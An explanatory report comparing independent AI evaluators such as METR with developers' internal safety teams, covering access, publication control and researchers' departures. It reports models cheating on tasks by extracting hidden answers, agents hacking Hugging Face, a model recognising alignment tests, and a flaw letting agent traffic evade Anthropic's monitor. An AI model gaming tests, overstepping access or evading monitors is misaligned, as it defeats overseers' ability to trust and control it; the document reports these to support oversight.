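# Independent AI safety evaluators and developers' own safety teams: who can say what about frontier AI

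## Who tests frontier AI systems, and what independence means

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI models that perform at or near the best level anyone has achieved, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that train these models, called developers, also test them and decide when to release them. When a developer says a model is safe enough to release, people outside the company need to know who has checked the claim and who is free to dispute it.

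The developer's own staff do much of the checking. Outside evaluators, which are organisations that test a developer's models or practices without being part of it, do some of the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between them. A company has insider access, but its conflict of interest makes its statements less credible. Outsiders without that conflict often see too little to judge the risk. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the demand for outside scrutiny, but their description fits the published cases well.

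### The four kinds of tester

An internal safety team consists of developer employees who test models, study risks or advise on release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of developers, divides their work into two stages, assessing what the model can do in dangerous fields and assessing the safeguards. For example, OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under this policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI staff combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments, and OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold and that the company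 had strengthened its protections accordingly. Internal teams have access that outsiders seldom match, and they report to the company that wants to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest there, including pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date.

Non-profit evaluators work from outside, usually by agreement with the developer. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which Beth Barnes founded in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) places Apollo Research and Transluce in the same small group of evaluators, most of them non-profits.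 The developer decides what an evaluator can see. It typically provides a version of the model shortly before launch, sometimes with safety filters removed, and occasionally shares internal documents. The evaluator gives its findings to the developer and publishes as much as their agreement allows.

Commercial evaluators sell testing as a service or do it alongside other business. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, became a partner of the US government's AI institute in February 2025. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement in which a developer, as the customer, could have Scale test its model, receive the results first, and then choose whether to pass them to the government. Consulting firms have also entered the field. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture to supply embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within a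 developer with access close to an employee's.

Government institutes are the remaining group. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute) have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems, which developers then fixed. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members work on shared evaluation methods. An institute answers to its government and has its own reasons to withhold some results. In a paper summarised by UK AISI, the Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold datasets on chemical, biological or cyber weapons and details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards.

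### From test to public statement

A finding goes through several steps before the public reads it. Testers first report their results in a memo or interim report to the people who will decide whether to release the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes repeated rounds of testing and fixing before that decision. If the developer releases the model, it also publishes a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anything that staff or partners want to publish separately may have to go through publication review, in which the developer approves it, asks for changes or blocks it.

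METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 took this route. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, the GPT-5 system card included a section on METR's work, and METR published its own longer account with some passages removed. When a reader later asked what had been cut, Sato, a METR staff member, listed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He wrote that none of the cuts affected the conclusions.

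Few readers get that much explanation. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now". System cards often give a result with little explanation of how the testers reached it. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. One partial remedy is a redaction statement, in which the evaluator says whether the developer removed anything important. METR includes one at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted in the text, no company removed anything that mattered to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they can hold it to a specific statement.

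### Five parts of independence

Independence has at least five parts, and an evaluator can have any of them without the others. SecureBio's published rules for its own work touch on all five, so they make a convenient guide. However, they are SecureBio's own account of its practice, and contracts between evaluators and developers seldom become public.

Funding is the most familiar part of independence. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it refuses any funding that depends on the result. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free use of their models.

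Ownership and governance determine who can direct an evaluator or replace its leaders. SecureBio gives no developer organisational or financial control over its research. An internal safety team cannot have this kind of independence, however honest its members are, because the developer employs them.

Choosing the method means deciding which tests to run and what counts as a failure. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them, so SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and compares the model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. It also reports results to developers as summary figures, so that nobody can work out which tasks to optimise for.

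Access means the versions of the model, the information and the time that an evaluator gets. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, because testing a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do if someone got round the refusals. Time can be the tighter limit. NPR reported that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra, and that SecureBio received four. According to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

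An evaluator has editorial independence, or the right to publish, if it can decide its own conclusions and release them without the developer's approval. SecureBio shows its reports to developers in advance so that they can point out confidential business information, but it does not let them remove a result for being unfavourable.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that these parts of independence can vary separately. METR is a non-profit and took no payment. Its access was good by the standards of the field. It had the final version of the model, another version that OpenAI called "railfree", the model's raw chain of thought (the text it produces while working through a problem) and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). METR also used its own method, which estimates a model's "time horizon" from a set of software tasks. The time horizon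 is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement.

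METR did not have the right to publish without OpenAI's approval. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR reported an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone at their request. That is easy to believe, since the post's content is unflattering. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR itself said that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

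An evaluator can also forgo special access and test a released model without anyone's approval. METR labels each of its evaluations either "Partnership" or "No company involvement", and its March 2025 test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has the second label. In such tests, METR sees little more than any customer can. Evaluators with more access take on confidentiality duties that continue beyond a single report. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality and tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, so the outsiders who know most about a developer are the most restricted in what they may say about it.

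### Evaluation, review, investigation and audit

Outside evaluators do several jobs, all of which news reports tend to call testing or auditing. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" to mean confirming whether a particular claim is true. METR's time-horizon test is an evaluation because it produces a measurement, which someone else may then use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

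Reviewing a risk report means checking whether the evidence supports a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic released its first such report in October 2025, on the risk that its models might sabotage human efforts, along with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR (2025) read unredacted drafts, obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions in the public version justified on balance. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low but disputed one step in the argument, because it thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of simple misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not have made obvious.

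Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was harsher than the earlier review and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. METR (2026) issued the review in an original and an updated version and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. This kind of work has grown. METR's *Updates* page lists four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between January and early November 2026, compared with two summaries of pre-release evaluations.

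Outside evaluators can investigate incidents after they happen. In July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises trying to understand the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a thorough investigation would require, among other things, the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents.

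An audit requires more than any of these. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. A frontier AI audit, in their sense, also requires deep access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, at which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say nobody yet has the technical or organisational means to do that.

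By November 2024, METR had published a clarification that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, some of it done while METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, was not an audit. METR called the work informal pilots or research collaborations and gave three reasons. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a decision to release. METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI had provided early versions of GPT-4, without the ability to train them further, and never provided the released version, which was better at solving problems.

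By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was working with the final version of the model and publishing its own report, so two of those complaints were much weaker. The developer kept legal control over conclusions drawn from non-public information, and METR still declined to call the result oversight.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether outside evaluators add anything. Arguments from incentives explain why a company might play down a bad result, but they don't show that any company did. Researchers who left a developer can describe what they saw and why they left, though each saw only one firm from one position. Documented disputes over publication come closest to showing suppression in practice, but disputes that ended quietly can't be studied. A published evaluation shows what outsiders were able to find and report under particular terms, and seldom shows whether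 the internal team already knew it. Quantitative evidence comes from older industries, where researchers have compared many audits and many company-funded studies under rules that differ from those in AI. Contracts, funding policies and laws establish what an evaluator is entitled to do, but we can't tell whether those entitlements hold until there is an actual disagreement.

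## The argument for outside evaluators, and its limits

### What each side brings

Internal safety teams usually know more about a model than any outsider will. They can test early versions during training and ask the engineers who built the model why it behaves as it does. If they find a problem, they can press for a change before anyone else has used the model. Outside evaluators usually arrive shortly before launch, and Brundage and colleagues note that these evaluators generally have a fraction of the developers' computing budget, staff and specialised tools.

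Insiders can still miss flaws in systems they know well. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws this exposed. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made the system misclassify the agents' traffic and become much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's staff had that knowledge but had not found the flaw, and an outsider without inside access would have had little chance of finding it.

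Brundage and colleagues suggest that a newcomer might notice more because people in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. Outsiders can also bring methods from other fields, and those who work with several developers can compare them and pass on safeguards that work. A company that expects an outside review may fix problems earlier. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured how large they are. Outsiders are also credible because they have no stake in the launch, provided that they are free to publish a bad result.

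### What developers say third parties are for

Developers describe the outsiders' job more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions for third-party assessments. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, such as by re-running the tests on a model that scored just below a danger threshold. Re-running them can expose mistakes in the original testing, biased scoring, or results that change when someone rewords a prompt. Robustness means testing the same safety claim with the outsider's own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, such as biosecurity specialists.

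The Forum holds that third parties complement internal teams without replacing them, and that they should receive only the minimum information necessary. The first point is reasonable, since a company that ships a product has to test it anyway. However, an outsider in that role is helping with the developer's own assessment, which gives the public little independent check. The Forum's list of what makes an assessment effective covers rigour, expertise, access and security, but not the evaluator's right to publish, which is what a sceptical reader most needs.

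OpenAI, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), describes outside testing as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Most of the playbook covers ways testers can get a wrong answer. Results depend heavily on the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after a mistake. A model can fail a long task in a simple harness and complete it in a better one. Results also depend on the testing budget. When UK AISI raised the budget in a cyberattack test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report such a score as a lower bound.

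OpenAI therefore gives evaluators guidance on how to get a model's best performance. It asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding-agent software, and it shares records of the model's reasoning when evaluators need them to look for deception. Advice from the company under test deserves some suspicion, but most of this advice would make a model look more dangerous. An exception is OpenAI's warning that testers may make a safeguard seem weaker than it is if they give the simulated attacker too large a budget. That may be true, but it also suits OpenAI, so the evaluator should choose the budget.

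### What silence tells a reader

Better testing doesn't solve the problem of selective disclosure, in which a source publishes good news and holds back bad news. If such a source issues no warning, readers can't tell whether its testers found nothing or the source withheld what they found. Published results can also be selective. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mention developers that report only results with safeguards in place, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

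An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious problem, and testers never raise a false alarm. When there is a problem, insiders find it 90% of the time, and the company publishes half of what they find. Outsiders have less access and find it only 60% of the time, but they publish everything they find.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 such models have the problem. Insiders find it in 180 of them, and the company publishes 90 of those findings. Of the 910 models without a published warning, 110 have the problem, so a reader who sees no warning should put the chance of a problem at 12.1%. Outsiders find the problem in 120 models and publish all 120 findings. Of the 880 models without a warning, 80 have the problem, or 9.1%. The reader therefore learns more from the absence of a warning when outsiders do the testing, even though insiders find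 60 more problems.

The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

| Who tests and what they publish (invented figures) | Problem models with a published warning, out of 200 | Problem models among those without a warning | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, publishing half | 90 | 110 of 910 | 12.1% |
| Outsiders, publishing all | 120 | 80 of 880 | 9.1% |
| Insiders, publishing all | 180 | 20 of 820 | 2.4% |
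| Outsiders, withholding a third | 80 | 120 of 920 | 13.0% |
| Insiders publishing half, and outsiders publishing all | 156 | 44 of 844 | 5.2% |

In the last row, the insiders' published findings leave 110 problem models without a warning. The outsiders find 60% of those, or 66, which leaves 44. This assumes the two groups work independently, so outsiders are as likely to catch a problem the insiders missed as any other. If both use similar tests, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the true figure will be higher than 5.2%.

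A general rule follows. Call the starting probability of a problem p, the chance that testers find it d, and the chance that they publish what they find q. When there is a problem, a warning appears with probability d × q. The chance of a problem after silence is then

p(1 − dq) / (1 − pdq).

For a given p, how reassuring silence is depends only on dq, the chance that a tester finds a problem and publishes it. The higher that chance, the more reassuring the silence. It is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for insiders and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for outsiders. Insiders would match outsiders if they published two thirds of their findings, and if they published more, their silence would be the better evidence. So outsiders can be worth having even if they are weaker testers, but how much they add depends on how often developers hold findings back, which the public doesn't know.

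The example leaves out repairs. If the company had fixed the 90 problems it didn't publish, only 20 of the 910 models without a warning would still be dangerous, or 2.2%. Much of the benefit of internal testing may come from such repairs. But when a company publishes no warning, readers can't tell whether it fixed a problem or released the model anyway.

### Access that depends on goodwill

In the example, the outsiders' whole advantage comes from publishing everything. If they withhold a third of their findings, a reader is worse off relying on them than on the secretive insiders. Brundage and colleagues explain why evaluators might withhold findings. Developers take part voluntarily and have most of the bargaining power over the terms. An evaluator that wants to test the next model has to stay on good terms with the company, so it may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that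 would jeopardize its access. And if an honest report leads to hostile press coverage, the developer has a reason to reveal less next time, and the evaluator has a reason to soften its conclusions.

An evaluator can soften a finding without lying, by choosing a milder word, leaving a worrying result for further study, or agreeing to a narrower question. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) see the problem across the whole field, which they say relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

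*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who can use their own judgement, communicate their findings without undue influence, repeat their tests and keep working over time. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects it examines, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access behind them never achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from the definition, because an evaluator whose provider can cut it off can't count as fully independent. Still, the cases show how people can contribute a great deal to an evaluation without controlling it. Kenya's AI Safety Institute, for example, wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for an international exercise in 2025, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran the models itself.

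Outside evaluators don't always give in to pressure to soften their findings. METR, for example, has published unwelcome conclusions about both Anthropic and OpenAI. But developers choose which evaluators to invite, and outsiders couldn't tell if an evaluator had toned down a report. Researchers have measured this kind of bias only among auditors in older industries, so the argument that it affects AI evaluators rests on their incentives.

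Voluntary access can also put the more open companies at a disadvantage. As Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on embedded assessments, a developer that lets evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The paper suggests several ways to reassure developers, including an exit clause that would let a company withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Such a clause would bring back selective disclosure, because companies could withdraw whenever they disliked the results. It is also in tension with the paper's recommendation that evaluators keep editorial control.

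### How access affects accuracy

An evaluator's chance of finding a problem depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. In a paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time, and argue that more of one can only partly make up for a lack of another.

With "black-box" access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its answers. Nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts, so evaluators can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. Refusals can also hide information a model could provide, so evaluators such as SecureBio ask for versions without safety training.

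"Grey-box" access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's inner workings or train it further on the evaluator's own data. An evaluator who can see the probability the model gave each word needs fewer trials to estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer. Further training can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal activity, which can reveal behaviour that no prompt had triggered.

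Information about the model helps evaluators interpret its behavior. For example, knowing the developer's standing instructions to the model helps them judge whether a failure reflects a lack of ability or a rule against answering. Short access periods limit what evaluators can do. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or re-run failed ones. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

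In its playbook, OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research that shows what an evaluator can miss by seeing only a model's answers. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately do badly if a high score might lead its developer to block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning records contained at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test. The comparison samples contained no such signs. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so Apollo had reason to treat the good result with caution.

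Poor access can also produce false alarms. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator without time to review the attempts would have published the higher figure. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer may update a model mid-test, or switch to a weaker version when its servers are busy, without telling the evaluator. These changes can make the evaluator's results too high or too low.

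Suppose that, in the invented example, outsiders also wrongly report a problem in 5% of the 800 sound models. They then issue 40 false warnings alongside 120 true ones, so a quarter of their warnings are wrong. When they report nothing, the chance that a model has a problem is only slightly higher than before, at 9.5% instead of 9.1%. But the developer now has a fair reason to question each warning, and the public has a harder time knowing which to take seriously.

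Giving outside evaluators more access doesn't necessarily leave the public better informed, because the developer may get more control over publication in return. If evaluators can find 80% of problems but the developer can block a quarter of their findings, they publish 60% of the problems (0.8 × 0.75). That is the same share as when they had less access, found 60% and published everything. The developer would know about more problems and might fix them, but readers could infer no more than before from the absence of a reported problem.

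### Objections to relying on outsiders

Developers can fairly complain that outsiders often lack context. An evaluator may use a poor harness, misread a safeguard, or treat as new a problem that the company has already fixed. It helps to give evaluators more context, and to let the developer correct factual errors before publication without giving it control over the conclusions. When METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, they asked how the company had compiled the data they were given and requested a fuller set of transcripts. A developer that refuses such requests has weak grounds for dismissing the findings for lack of context.

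Deeper access increases the risk of leaks. The word probabilities that make tests more precise can also help someone work out a model's size and architecture. A version without safety training could help a criminal, and evaluators who visit several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, supplying the devices that evaluators use, and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strict enough rules could pose less risk of passing on know-how than employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival. Many of these safeguards come from banking and nuclear inspection and have only a short record in AI companies. Even so, the risk of leaks is mainly a reason to control how evaluators handle information, and it doesn't justify stopping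 them from publishing a conclusion that reveals no secrets.

Outside testing may also reassure people more than it should. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". The public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. Readers of AI evaluations can make the same mistake. In the invented example, the outsiders missed 80 problem models, so their silence about a model doesn't prove that it is safe. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels partly to tell readers how much an auditor took on trust.

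Kalkar and colleagues would treat an evaluator's findings as evidence and let regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows from them. They would also limit each finding to a particular version and use of a system. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a finding can go out of date quickly. These limits are sensible, but people can easily repeat a label such as "independently tested" without mentioning them.

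Evaluators may also have ideological leanings. METR concentrates on the loss of control over AI agents, and a group that exists to study a danger may be quick to see it. Such a leaning could affect which tests it runs and how it interprets unclear results. It could even lead an evaluator to publicise alarming results and hold back reassuring ones. METR's published record offers some evidence against this, since METR accepted Anthropic's low estimate of sabotage risk and cautioned against relying on its own most alarming figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

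Kalkar and colleagues worry more about which risks evaluators choose to study. They argue that current plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglect the everyday harms of AI in use. Two of them have a stake in this argument because they run a project that tests AI under everyday conditions, but they are right that an evaluator can report every result honestly and still leave out the risks it chose not to study. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which risks call for independent evaluation. Evaluators would submit a plan before they start and justify any change to it. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, which would remove one reason to bias their results either way.

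## Why researchers leave developers for outside work

Many people who test or criticise frontier developers from outside used to work for one. Some said they left to publish more freely, or because they thought the public would be more likely to believe them if they had no employer to defend. Others said they disagreed with their company's strategy or feared where the whole industry was heading.

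### Beth Barnes and METR

Beth Barnes decided to leave OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years there working on safety and forecasting. She told TIME that she thought a neutral third party should be developing AI evaluations. She also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to be more comfortable and more effective arguing for safety from outside. "I am not very good at navigating political things," she said. Her difficulty was having to get along with the people she was criticising, and nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI blocked her research.

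Barnes started alone, within a safety organisation, the Alignment Research Center, and named her project ARC Evals. It first studied whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and spread copies of itself across the internet. This required less specialist knowledge than testing for biological weapons, and Barnes worried about AI that nobody could simply turn off. ARC Evals became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023.

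A researcher who leaves a developer for METR still faces limits on what they can say, because METR accepts confidentiality duties in return for access. Those limits are probably looser than a developer's, judging by how bluntly METR has written about both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Miles Brundage and AVERI

Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. His teams had started the company's outside testing programme and led work on its first system cards. In his last role he advised executives and the board on "AGI readiness", or how prepared OpenAI and the world were for increasingly capable AI. He gave several reasons for leaving in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* and said they were hard to rank.

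One reason was that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought some constraints were reasonable for a company, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policy, but for him they had "become too much". His complaint was mainly about policy research, which he thought benefited from being done outside a company more often than safety and security work did. He did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a safety finding.

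Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day, and he thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. The same suspicion weakened his warnings, because people often dismiss it as hype when someone at an AI company says that the technology is advancing quickly and governments should hurry. He expected to lose access to some inside information by leaving, but thought public information was enough to make the case for urgency.

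OpenAI broke up Brundage's team as he left. Obsolete's *End of an Era* treated the news as a sign that the old OpenAI was gone. Brundage described where each group would move and did not list the change among his reasons for leaving. But at least one member of OpenAI's policy staff left afterwards and cited both his departure and the end of the team.

Brundage left OpenAI on good terms. The company offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and assured him it would not require review before publication. He welcomed the offer but had not decided whether to accept it, because the support might reduce his independence, or appear to.

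His next project was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit he formally announced on 15 January 2026. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), he said of developers, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts." AVERI studies how audits of AI companies should work and promotes policies that would encourage them. It does not plan to conduct audits itself, and Brundage expects accounting firms, testing firms or start-ups to do that. *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses AVERI's argument that auditors should examine the organisations that build AI as well as their models, and the difficulty of staying close to the industry while remaining independent of it. That difficulty is milder for AVERI than for METR because AVERI, as a think tank, doesn't rely on developers to let it test their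 next models.

### Other departures

The table lists eight people who left a developer and gave reasons in public. The last column shows whether they objected to limits on what they themselves could say or publish.

| Person and former employer | Left | Reason given | Next step | Limits on own speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes, OpenAI | Summer 2022 | Wanted a neutral body to develop tests; expected to be more effective as an outside critic | ARC Evals, later METR | Partly |
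| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Thought the company put products ahead of safety | Anthropic | No |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Wanted to publish more freely, be less biased and work on industry-wide issues | AVERI | Yes |
| Nicholas Carlini, Google DeepMind | 2025 | Found it much harder to get papers approved | Anthropic | Yes |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Thought the stakes were too high and safety research needed more time | METR | No |
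| Joe Benton, Anthropic | August 2026 | Thought the public could not see what developers were doing | METR | No |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic | About August 2026 | Doubted that Anthropic made the world better off | Talks with people across the field | No |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Feared a race to AI that improves itself | Unclear | No |

Leike and Carlini left one developer for another. Leike had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, Fortune (2024) noted a report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its other research. Leike criticised the company for favouring "shiny products" over safety and then joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). He still thought a developer was a good place to do safety research.

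Nicholas Carlini, who works on security and privacy, complained most directly about publication. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over his several years at Google DeepMind, because leadership did not share his beliefs about security and privacy research. He no longer felt able to do the work he thought most important. He went to Anthropic, so he evidently thought changing companies could solve the problem. Outside organisations have less to offer a researcher like him if a rival developer will let him publish.

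Engels, Benton, Zarkesh and Coxon all left within a few weeks of each other in late summer 2026. Engels had enjoyed his work on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) quotes his fear of a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years. He wanted developers to slow down so that their systems' abilities did not outpace anyone's ability to align them (make them reliably act as people intend). At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether current remedies are good enough. The high stakes explain why he works on safety, but they could equally be a reason to do it inside a company.

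Benton had managed a team at Anthropic that worked on scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise AI systems that may exceed their own abilities. He explained more fully why he chose an evaluator in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), where he argued that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He would like companies to limit how fast AI improves, but doubted that governments would find the political will while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A developer could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. In a post on X reprinted in The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits* (2026), he added that people had learned of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI's agents had broken out onto the public internet.

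Benton's argument is about what companies tell the public. He did not say Anthropic had stopped him from publishing anything. He hoped METR could show that independent checks were possible, which would give companies more reason to address the risks.

Zarkesh, who did not work in safety, joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to operate computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November, Zarkesh (2026) described how good intentions can lead a company to take more risks. If Anthropic's staff believe it will do more good with AI than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety. They also have a reason to think badly of competitors, since a kinder view would weaken the case for racing them.

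As evidence, Zarkesh pointed to Anthropic's removal of a commitment to pause its own progress under certain conditions. He credited the company with embedding outside evaluators, delaying its next frontier training run and moving many researchers to safety work. The letter is a criticism of strategy, and he did not describe anyone silencing him.

Coxon's resignation drew by far the most attention. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in total, according to Huamani (2026), and announced on 8 September that he was leaving, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He most feared a race to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human help. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

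Coxon was less critical of Anthropic than the coverage might suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that the paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive, and Zarkesh said something similar two months later. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. His testimony is evidence about competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke its own rules.

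### How far the reasons concern communications

Of the eight, only Brundage and Carlini cited limits on publication as a reason for leaving. Barnes's reason was similar, since she wanted to disagree openly with OpenAI. The others objected mainly to what the companies were doing.

Coxon did complain about how developers talk to the public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, the public hears a milder version of what insiders believe, even when nobody withholds a test result. An outside evaluator could do little about that beyond publishing evidence that people can judge for themselves.

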